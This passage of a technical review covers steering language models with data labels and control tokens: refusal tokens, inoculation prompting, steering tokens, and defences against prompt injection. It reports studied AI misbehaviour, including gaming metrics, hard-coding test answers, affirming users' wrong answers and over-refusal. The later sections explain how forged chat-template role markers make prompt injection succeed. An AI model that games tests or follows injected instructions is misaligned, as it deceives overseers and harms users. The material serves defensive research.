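Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Under the labelling argument, they should have been worse at it, because a model can't recognise what it has never learned. A plausible explanation is that medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model can learn to refuse unfamiliar terms. Toxicity, by contrast, can occur in writing on any subject, and telling an insult from a report of one probably takes some exposure to insults.

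A token in a training text is both a target to predict and context for the tokens after it, so leaving it out of the loss doesn't hide it from the model. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates the two roles by comparing loss masking, which removes the token as a target, with a per-token quality label, which changes how the model uses it as context. The label is a learned vector added to the token's input, so the model still learns to predict the corrupted token but can discount it when predicting later ones.

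Lee, Han and Yun (2026) make the current case for labels in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They worked on biology, where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. They continued pretraining finished models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, putting a special token before each hazardous sentence. In fine-tuning, the models learned to refuse hazardous questions unless the token was present. The public uses the models without the token.

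| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General and biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Labels | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too much. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, this model refused 48.2% of the ordinary virology questions, compared with 30.1% for the model with labels. They then varied what share of the answers taught under the token were correct. Refusals were more selective in runs that retained more of the hazardous knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. The effect is moderate, but it comes from a randomised intervention.

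Lee and colleagues did not test filtering, so their result doesn't show that labelling data works better than deleting it. The choice depends mainly on who might obtain the model. Their model still has the hazardous knowledge and produces it when given the token, so they assume that the provider keeps the weights and controls the tokenizer. Deletion is safer for knowledge that would be dangerous in a leaked or openly released model. Labels look better for unwanted styles of behaviour, since the model has to recognise those styles anyway.

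Developers can also add good text to the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave 6.9-billion-parameter models extra documents about well-behaved AI systems, without labels. The models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

### Dearnaley's proposal to forbid the bad tag

Korbak and colleagues' result led Dearnaley (2023) to lower his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* proposes a general method of control based on that result. It replaces Korbak and colleagues' single tokens with pairs of tags that mark the start and end of a passage. Generation begins inside a passage tagged as good, and the program blocks the tokens that would close it or open a bad one.

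Dearnaley also wanted many kinds of tags, for deceit, power-seeking, criminality, anger and so on. A company could forbid anger in a customer-service bot and allow it in a program that writes fiction. It could also make a tag less probable without ruling it out. At every token, the program could read the probability of a forbidden tag just before setting it to zero, and a high probability would be a warning that the model was about to misbehave. Safe Beam Search later put a version of this into practice.

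One objection is that the model still contains everything it learned under the bad tags. Dearnaley replies that a language model has no aims of its own and only predicts text, simulating characters as it does so, and that a badly behaved character never appears if the model can't start a passage tagged as bad. The reply assumes that the model recognises its own bad text as bad.

Another objection is that classifiers make mistakes. He answers that labelling old human writing is much easier than catching a clever AI in a lie, because the people who wrote it weren't trying to fool the classifier. He concedes that protection against skilled, deliberate attacks will be hard. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the scorer misses a share $m$ of toxic sentences and never flags a clean one, and that a share $r$ of the natural continuations of some text is toxic. Among continuations labelled good,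 the toxic share is then

$$\frac{mr}{mr+1-r}.$$

Suppose a scorer mislabels a fraction $m$ of toxic text as good and labels all other text correctly. If a fraction $r$ of the continuations of a text are toxic, then toxic text makes up $mr/(mr+1-r)$ of the continuations labeled good. With $m=10\%$, this share is 0.2% after a neutral text where $r=2\%$, but 13% after a hostile prompt where $r=60\%$. A model trained on these labels can therefore produce more toxic text under attack, even when conditioned on the good label and even though the scorer is equally accurate in both cases. This is consistent with the steady rise in toxicity over Korbak and colleagues' ten rounds of adversarial prompting.

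The categories are also coarse, since anger varies by degree but its tag is yes-or-no. Dearnaley suggests tags for several levels of intensity. He accepts that someone has to list the categories in advance, so the method covers misbehaviour that resembles what people do, but probably not new kinds that a superintelligent system might invent. Changing a tag also means repeating pretraining, so he would try out new tags by fine-tuning first.

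### Testing the model without the label

Researchers can check Dearnaley's first reply by training a model on bad behaviour under a label and then removing the label. In inoculation prompting, developers do this by fine-tuning a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour under a system prompt instructing it to produce that behaviour, then deploying it without the prompt. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). Much of the research on inoculation prompting, most of it in preprints, concerns emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

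The experiment closest to pretraining is by O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly only when a new token is present. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with that token present. Tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, against 49% for a comparison model that had not been trained on the documents. For other kinds of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and a plain English inoculation prompt worked better than the token on dangerous advice.

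How much leaks depends heavily on the behaviour. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models of about 30 billion parameters, either without a label, with an English label, or with a token whose embedding they had first trained to stand for the behaviour. These are the results for their Qwen model when nothing in the prompt asks for the behaviour, as percentages or as scores out of 100:

| Behaviour | No label in training | English label | Learned token |
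|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Hard-coding answers to programming tests | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Affirming a user's wrong answer | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 |
| Harassment in replies | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Labels contained the hard-coded answers almost completely. They did little about harassment, and the learned token barely affected agreement with wrong answers.

The behaviour can also return when a prompt only resembles the label. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called the code malicious. The trained model looked much better in standard tests, but misbehaved again when a system prompt mentioned insecure code. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model. O'Brien and colleagues likewise saw misbehaviour rise under prompts similar to those used in training, even without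 their special token. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that more of the suppressed behaviour returns the closer a prompt brings the model's internal state to the one the training label produced. Similarity of wording predicted this less well.

A label that users can't type is therefore safer than one in English. In a pilot with one training run, Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used a label that combined an English prompt with a reserved token. The unwanted trait appeared in 74.4% of answers when both were present, and in at most 17.3% when the English prompt appeared without the token. Africa and Holmes go further and delete the learned token's embedding before deployment. Where the test was informative, a user who typed the English description got misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time from models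 trained with an English label, and at most 8% of the time from models trained with a token that was later deleted.

In Lee and colleagues' model, typing the token into hazardous questions slightly raised the refusal rate, from 86.3% to 88.8%. It may have failed to reduce refusals because the token had always come directly before the answer in fine-tuning, where users of a hosted model can't insert text.

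Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. An automated prompt search by an attacker with the model's weights brought the behaviour back nearly as far as with an English label in one model, about half as far in another, and not at all in the third. They also tested a method that sends what the model learns from bad examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before deployment. It leaked less on their main tasks, but two of the three models lost more of the good traits they were meant to learn from the same examples.

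## Control tokens added to a finished model

Most people who want to steer a language model start from one that someone else pretrained. They can add a control token by fine-tuning all the model's weights on text that contains the token, or by freezing the model and training only the new token's embedding, which is a few thousand numbers.

### Refusal tokens and their threshold

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to begin every reply with a token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The training data mixed ordinary chats with about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. One version has a single refuse token, and another has five, for requests that are unsafe, incomplete, unsupported by the model, without a definite answer, or addressed to the model as if it were a person.

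The good and bad labels used in pretraining were mainly for the program to set. Here the model predicts the token itself, so the program can read the token's probability before the reply starts. For a conversation $x$, the program emits the refuse token if

$$p(\text{refuse}\mid x)>T,$$

and otherwise emits the respond token. The developer can change the threshold $T$ at any time without retraining.

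Suppose a model receives eight requests. It should refuse four of them, and its refusal probabilities for those are 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. It should answer the other four, for which its refusal probabilities are 0.55, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Threshold $T$ | Refused in total | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
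| 0.1 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

No threshold classifies all eight requests correctly, because the model ranks one harmless request (0.55) above two that it should refuse. Moving $T$ changes how many requests the model refuses, but only training can change their ranking. Adding near misses to the training data improved the ranking in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Finding a good threshold takes little compute, since it requires one pass through the model per request and no full replies.

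With five tokens, a developer can adjust each kind of refusal separately. When Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for two categories, refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for requests that treat the model as a person, and from 85.6% to 93.6% for questions without a definite answer. Wrong refusals of near misses rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With the single token, the same threshold raised wrong refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%.

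The rule for categories mainly raises refusal rates. If no selected category passes its threshold, the program emits the most probable token, which may still be a refuse token. To lower the rate for a category, the team suppressed its token. This worked for most categories, but the model often used another category's token to refuse requests that treat it as a person.

The first token also doesn't fully determine the rest of the reply. In the single-token model, 14% of the replies that began with the respond token were refusals. When Jain and colleagues forced the respond token on XSTest, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, refusals of unsafe prompts fell only from 90.5% to 63.5%. The token therefore can't switch refusals off, which is reassuring if someone manages to insert it, though the team expects an API to filter it out.

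The average score on general tests was about 62% with or without token training. Wrong refusals of near misses fell from 18.2% to 13.3% with the training, even with no threshold set, though they rose slightly when Mistral was the base model.

### From attribute strings to reasoning effort

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to follow settings that the developer writes into the prompt. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early example from NVIDIA, offered an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't let users change the model's values at run time. A scoring model first learns from human ratings to grade replies on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. It then grades the replies in existing datasets, and developers fine-tune the main model on those replies with their grades in the prompt. Users can then put the grades they want in their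 own prompts. This is CTRL's method with several graded labels in place of a single code for the text's source. *HelpSteer* (2023) used it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and grades from 0 to 4.

Nothing in this training checks that a reply actually earns the requested grades. *HelpSteer2* (2024) names this as a weakness and describes a second version that addresses it. For a prompt $x$, reply $y$ and grades $a$, Bayes' rule gives

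$$p(y\mid a,x)\propto p(a\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The scoring model estimates the first factor on the right-hand side, so developers can work out the distribution of replies that fit the grades and train the main model towards it.

The evidence for the original method is mixed. NVIDIA reported that its 43-billion-parameter model scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, against 646.25 for the larger Guanaco 65B. But *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented the method with several steps changed, and the resulting model drifted far from its starting model and had very high perplexity. Castillo and colleagues still used attribute strings in 2026, to fine-tune a baseline model.

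A far more common setting today controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to reason at low, medium and high effort by putting keywords such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. These keywords are ordinary text but work as a control code. According to OpenAI's documentation, its software for the gpt-oss conversation format has an effort field in the system message. For OpenAI's hosted models, developers set effort as a field in each request.

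Other developers offer similar scales. According to *Exstill* (2026), which summarises their documentation, the settings for Claude models range from low to max, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 offer low, high and max. The names don't always correspond to separate modes. Cerebras, which hosts models, lists low, high and max for GLM 5.3 Flash, whereas *Argo-Bench* (2026) treats low on that model as another name for high.

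An effort level changes the average amount of reasoning without setting a fixed budget. On the bias questions in *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b reasoned for an average of 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. At low effort, at least half of the replies contained no reasoning. More effort helps mostly on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b solved 69.2% of the hardest third of items at high effort and 53.8% at low, but high effort gave no such advantage on the easiest third. On *Argo-Bench*, which tests agents on data work, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 51.8 at extra-high.

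The extra reasoning makes the model slower and more expensive to run. GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% at high effort and 34.5% at max on its developer's own coding benchmark, while its output grew from about 50,000 to 75,000 tokens per task.

Some models also have a switch that turns thinking off. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes a version in which the program inserts an empty thinking block after the user's prompt, so the model continues as if its thinking had already ended. The model can still reason in the answer itself. In one test condition in *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep thinking when told not to, thinking is switched off but the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking, to bring the reasoning back in the visible answer.

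### Training only the token's vector

All the methods so far change the model's weights. With the weights $\theta$ frozen, a developer can instead search for an embedding $e$ that makes the desired output $y$ more probable after input $x$, by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x,e).$$

Lester and colleagues (2021) called this prompt tuning and used it to adapt a model to one task at a time. Training still has to compute gradients through the whole network, but afterwards one copy of the model can serve everybody, and without the token it works exactly as it did before. Each new behaviour takes a few kilobytes to store. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

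**Steering tokens.** Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained tokens for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in lower case, or in 10 to 50 words. They used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output under different conditions. The "teacher" receives the prompt $x$ with a written instruction $I_b$, and the "student" receives the prompt followed by the token $b$. Both are the same frozen model. Training adjusts only the token's embedding, to reduce

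$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,I_b)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,b)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The team used ten wordings of each instruction so that the token would capture what the wordings have in common.

A token trained to imitate an instruction should work about as well as the instruction, and for single behaviours it did: 92.0% of answers from Qwen3-8B complied with the token and 91.7% with the text. The more interesting results concern combinations. Radevski and colleagues trained one more token to stand between two behaviour tokens, this time with a teacher that received both written instructions. They kept the behaviour tokens frozen. They also added a penalty on the similarity between the new vector and the existing ones,

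$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}+\lambda\sum_{b}\cos^2(e_{\text{comp}},e_b),$$

with $\lambda=0.5$, so that the composition token wouldn't turn into a copy of some behaviour. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement, for combinations absent from the composition token's training.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
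| Tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Tokens joined by the composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Composition token and written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

Control tokens don't outperform plain instructions on every model. The main comparison tested three behaviours on seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Tokens alone did better than instructions alone on three models, about the same on one and worse on three. Using both beat instructions alone on all seven, by 2.4 to 12.7 points. This gain is more dependable, but it requires keeping the instructions that the tokens were supposed to replace.

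When asked to combine four behaviours, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied 53.5% of the time with tokens and 64.4% with written instructions. Reordering the tokens changed the result by 60 points on average. Radevski and colleagues see these results as strong evidence that the composition token is a general operator, which seems too strong a claim given that the tokens did worse than instructions in this test. They found little loss of quality, with correct answers from Qwen3-8B rated 4.9 out of 5 under both methods, but those ratings exclude answers that failed a requirement.

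**Concept Tokens.** Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, did without example answers. They collected definitions of a concept, replaced every mention of its name with a new token, and trained that token's embedding to predict the definitions. If $d$ is a definition and $d_t$ its $t$-th token, the loss is

$$-\sum_{d}\sum_{t}\log p_{\theta}(d_t\mid d_{<t},e_c),$$

which is the ordinary pretraining loss with everything frozen except $e_c$. A developer then puts the token in the system prompt, with an instruction to do what it stands for or to avoid it.

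Their first concept was hallucination, the invention of facts. They tested it on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4-bit weights.

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Avoid the token's concept | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Produce the token's concept | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| Avoid "hallucinations", in plain words | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

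The token clearly has an effect in both directions, but it has no advantage here over the plain word. With either one, the model invents fewer facts because it answers fewer questions, and it also gives fewer correct answers.

The second concept, recasting, suits the method better. In language teaching, recasting means repeating a pupil's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. When the pupil's answer contained an error, the model recast it 62.3% of the time with the token and 16.7% with the word "recasting", which mostly led to explicit corrections. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the rate to 94.0%, but the model then also "corrected" 90.1% of error-free answers, compared with 53.9% with the token. It also asked the follow-up question its instructions required only 63.1% of the time, compared with 98.0% with the token.

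A single vector stores facts poorly. Sastre and Rosá trained one token's vector on a long invented article about a tower in Montevideo. The model then treated the token as a famous tower in that city, but made up names, dates and heights.

### Five tokens against prompt injection

An embedding trained to imitate a written instruction has little reason to outperform it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained directly on the behaviour they wanted instead. They put five new vectors $t=(t_1,\dots,t_5)$, about 20,000 numbers in total, in front of the whole input and minimised

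$$-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid t,x).$$

Half of the training inputs $x$ have an instruction injected into the data. The target $y$ is always the original model's answer to the clean input, which preserves the model's usual style. Training took an hour on four A100 processors for each of the four open models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The table shows averages over these models. The first four columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. "Optimised attack" means text tuned by an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the defensive vectors.

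| Defence | TaskTracker | SEP | InjecAgent (tool use) | Optimised attack | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 79.6% | 26.6% | 95.2% | 29.8% |
| User's instruction repeated after the data | 11.0% | 64.3% | 12.8% | 99.8% | 29.9% |
| DefensiveTokens | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| StruQ, which fine-tunes all weights | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 28.8% | 28.1% |

Five vectors defend against fixed text attacks almost as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and far better than the written reminder. They reduce quality only slightly. The average win rate hardly changes, though Falcon 3 lost 1.5 points, and Qwen2.5's win rate on the SEP requests fell from 54.1% to 50.5%.

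The tool-use results vary across models. On Qwen2.5, DefensiveTokens did worse than the repeated instruction, with an attack success rate of 15.8% compared with 11.7%. An attacker who can optimise against DefensiveTokens still succeeds about half the time, so they are not enough on their own to protect anything valuable.

The learned vectors are much larger than those of words. For Llama 3.1, the absolute values in a vocabulary embedding add up to 34 on average, and those in a defensive one to 4,332. This probably explains why searching for a better written prompt didn't get comparable results. Position mattered too. At the end of the input, the five vectors stopped the fixed attacks but cut Llama 3.1's win rate from 28.5% to 5.1%. The attention mask lets tokens attend only to earlier ones, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' suggestion that tokens at the start can attend to everything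 after them. Steering tokens work well at the end of a prompt, so the best position seems to depend on the token's purpose.

Training only a few vectors also limits how much can be learned. When Chen and colleagues switched to the harder training objective from SecAlign, another fine-tuning defence, the win rate with a single token fell from 28.4% to 18.7%. Fine-tuning gave almost equal win rates under the two objectives.

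### Competition with the rest of the prompt

Because attention weights sum to one, a control token's influence can shrink as the prompt grows. Suppose the token has a score of 5 at some position and each of $n$ other tokens has a score of 0. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+n},$$

or about 60% with 100 other tokens, 13% with 1,000 and 1.5% with 10,000. A real model has many attention heads and can learn much higher scores, so a long document needn't drown out the token. But nothing in the architecture guarantees its share, and text in the prompt can attract attention of its own. The optimised attacks on DefensiveTokens show how far an adversary can push this without touching the tokens themselves.

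DefensiveTokens are also the same for every input, so they don't show which part is the user's request and which is the email. Chen and colleagues used each model's existing role markers for that, putting the trusted instruction after the system marker and the outside data after the user marker.

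## Chat templates and the source of a role marker's authority

Chen and colleagues could use role markers to separate the request from the email because chat models already have them. Before a model reads a conversation, the program that runs the model writes the conversation into a chat template, a fixed pattern of role markers and text. Every family of models has its own template, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists entirely different marker tokens for the same role in different families.

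### A conversation in OpenAI's format

OpenAI has published the template on which it trained its gpt-oss models. It uses seven reserved tokens:

| Marker | Function |
|---|---|
| Start | Opens a message and its header, which begins with the role |
| Channel | Introduces the name of a channel in the header |
| Constrain | Introduces the data type of a tool call |
| Message | Ends the header, so that the content follows |
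| End | Closes the message |
| Call | Ends the model's output when it wants to use a tool |
| Return | Ends the model's output when its answer is complete |

Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" The program writes the start marker, the word "user", the message marker, the question and the end marker. It then adds another start marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there by naming a channel, which is "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls and "final" for text that the user should see. The model writes these markers itself, and the program uses them to determine what to display and when to run a tool.

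In the example of the supplier's email, the model would write a request to the mail tool and end it with the call marker. The program would fetch the email and add it as a new message, with the tool's name in the header where the role normally goes. Any instruction hidden in the email would then sit between that header and an end marker.

The start marker is token 200006 in the vocabulary and has its own row in the embedding table, but the role names are ordinary words. The word "system" has the same embedding in a header as in an email, and only the reserved tokens around it make it a role name.

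The format has five roles, ranked here from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message contains the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort. A company's standing instructions go in the developer message, which is equivalent to the system prompt in other formats.

The template also determines which parts of a conversation stay in the model's input. Once the model has given a final answer, the program should drop the reasoning behind it, but reasoning that led to a tool call has to stay until the final answer is complete. The gpt-oss models do not work correctly without the format. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies that host the models that a wrong format can cause cascading problems in the output, and at the least makes tool calls worse.

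### How the markers get their meaning

Post-training teaches the model what the markers mean. The model trains on many conversations written in the template, and the loss usually counts only the tokens that the assistant should produce. With $A$ for the set of their positions, the quantity to reduce is

$$-\sum_{t\in A}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The user's text and the markers around it remain in the context, and the model learns to use them because they help it predict the reply. For instance, a question between user markers precedes an answer, and a tool's result precedes text that uses it.

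Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe how this arrangement came about. An early language model given "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?", so people wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to get an answer. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers that only the program inserts, and added further roles as needed. Ye and colleagues propose that each role exists to separate two training goals. For example, reasoning should be free to explore and backtrack, while an answer should be short and clean, and a single reward for both would penalise one of them. Their experiments don't test this theory of what roles are for.

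A model could keep track of roles from the markers alone. If $m(t)$ is the position of the latest start marker before position $t$, the role at $t$ is the token right after that marker:

$$r(t)=x_{m(t)+1},\qquad m(t)=\max\{j<t : x_j=\text{start marker}\}.$$

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that a two-layer transformer could compute a rule of this kind. The first layer would flag every token that directly follows a start marker, and the second would attend to the most recent flagged token, so the wording of a message could never change the result. But training rewards good predictions regardless of how the model makes them, and the preprint argues that many other rules fit the training conversations well and fail on hostile or unusual input. For instance, a model could infer the role from a passage's style, since text between user markers nearly always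 sounds like a user.

### One reserved token or several subwords

Even a model that followed the rule exactly would be safe only if ordinary text could never produce a start marker. Every marker is written as a short string of characters, which anyone can type into an email. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. The tokenizer can encode these characters as one reserved token or as six ordinary subwords. Both decode to the same text, so nobody can tell them apart in a log.

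The tokenizer runs on the server, so the company running the model, rather than the attacker, decides whether a role marker written in text becomes the reserved token or ordinary subwords. The outcome often depends on default settings. vLLM, a common serving program, produces the reserved token even when the characters come from a tool's result, while an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers produces subwords. Some hosted services reject text that contains these markers.

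Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that imitating the chat template raised the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 5.2% to 32.1%. But a forged marker has both a text and a token, and earlier experiments changed the two together. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much of the marker's effect comes from the reserved token. They kept every byte of the prompt the same and switched only between the two encodings.

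The main test is InjecAgent, in which a model reads a tool result that contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the model then calls the tool that the attacker named. The team ran 400 direct-harm cases, in which that tool does something damaging, and 400 data-stealing cases.

Encoding the markers as subwords also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model on its own. A control condition therefore keeps the reserved tokens and splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool's result until the prompt has the same number of tokens. The gap of interest is

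$$\Delta=\mathrm{ASR}(\text{reserved tokens, matched length})-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{subwords}),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The first four columns of figures below are success rates for direct harm. In the fourth, the injection names the roles in plain words and has no markers.

| Model | Reserved | Reserved, matched length | Subwords | Plain words | Gap, direct harm | Gap, data stealing |
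|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 points | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 points | 65.5 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 points | 0.5 points |

The extra tokens had almost no effect, but the encoding of the markers had a very large effect on three of the four model families. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, attacks with forged markers encoded as subwords do worse than attacks with no markers.

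### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the subword version depends mostly on the text of the markers. Capitalising one letter of each marker, which leaves its length and token count unchanged, lowered the rate by 39 points. The same change shifted the rate by less than 10 points on the other models tested, including the larger Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-8B normally reasons before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, success with subword markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, so the gap between the two grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. A plausible explanation is that the model needs some reasoning to work out from the characters that a new turn has supposedly begun, and that the reserved token makes this reasoning unnecessary.

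The 8-point figure also depends on the details of the attack. Across three versions of the forged text, the gap ranged from none to 18.8 points on Qwen3-8B and from 55 to 62 on Llama-3.1. When the markers were split into one token per character instead of the usual subwords, the gap on Qwen3-8B was 54 points, so the model recognises them far better as subwords than letter by letter.

This last result contradicts an earlier one. Deng and colleagues (2026) split markers into single characters on the same model and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call moved only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that reserved tokens hardly matter. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same shift when they took the same measurement, but they attribute its small size to a ceiling effect. The earlier study looked only at cases where the attack already worked. The probability in those cases was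 above 99% from the start, so the measurement could hardly show a difference.

The gap is smaller in complete agent tasks, partly because the attacks succeed less often. Over 409 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. On a set of banking tasks, with length matched, the success rate against Llama-3.1 was 19.1% with reserved tokens and 6.7% with subwords.

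### Replacing the marker's vector

A reserved token differs from the subwords that spell the same text in two ways. It is a single token, and it has a special vector. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhan and colleagues replaced only the input vector at each forged marker and left the token sequence unchanged. They tested two models on all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark.

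| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| That of another reserved control token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| That of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average of the marker's subword vectors | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| For comparison: marker encoded as subwords | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On Llama-3.1, most of the effect depends on which vector is at that position. The average of the subword vectors also occupies a single position, but it recovers only about a third of the difference between the subwords and the reserved token. The differences on Qwen3-8B are small, as expected from the main results.

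The second row is the most surprising because neither substitute token opens a turn, yet both worked about as well as the real marker. The token used for Llama-3.1 marks calls to built-in tools, and the one used for Qwen3-8B marks the end of a text. A model that followed the rule for $r(t)$ would have ignored the forged turn because it had no start marker. These models seem instead to respond to any control token at that point. Changing the forged turn's role from system to user likewise moved the gap by less than 3 points on both models, although it reduced the gap by 25 points on GLM-4.5.

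### Base models and instruction-tuned models

If post-training gives the markers their authority, a base model should respond to them much less. Zhan and colleagues couldn't count base models' tool calls, because these models don't end their turns. So they gave each model the same prompt, ending just before a tool's name, and compared the logits (the inputs to the final softmax) for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The difference between these logits is the log odds between the two tools. The table shows how much this difference rises when the markers are reserved tokens instead of subwords, at matched length.

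| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A rise of 0.68 multiplies the odds in favour of the attacker's tool by $e^{0.68}$, or about 2, and a rise of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. None of the base models significantly preferred the reserved token, and two preferred the subwords. Instruction tuning moved all three pairs in the same direction.

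The sizes are harder to interpret. Seed-OSS-36B ends up with a preference of only 0.33, yet the reserved tokens accounted for almost 59 points of attack success on that model. The test measures the scores at one forced position, so it misses whatever the model would have done before that position.

Zhan and colleagues attribute their results to post-training, where reserved markers occur only at real boundaries between turns. The model therefore learns to treat a marker's vector as a signal that a new turn has begun, possibly one with instructions in it, and a forged marker with the same vector has the same effect. Without the vector, the model has to infer turn boundaries from the text. This explanation fits the three pairs and the tests without reasoning, but nobody has trained a model with differently placed markers to see whether the preference changes.

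### Tokenizers that leave tool markers uncovered

One defence is to encode every marker in outside text as subwords. Hugging Face has an option for this, but it only splits tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations declare role markers special but list the tokens that open and close a tool's result as ordinary vocabulary additions. The option leaves those tokens whole without reporting an error.

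Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. Of these, 33 configurations, used by 255 of the models, left at least one tool or reasoning marker uncovered. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have this gap, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss do not. When the team forged only the uncovered markers, the reserved encoding still raised attack success by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. The uncovered tool markers matter most because outside material enters an agent mostly through tools.

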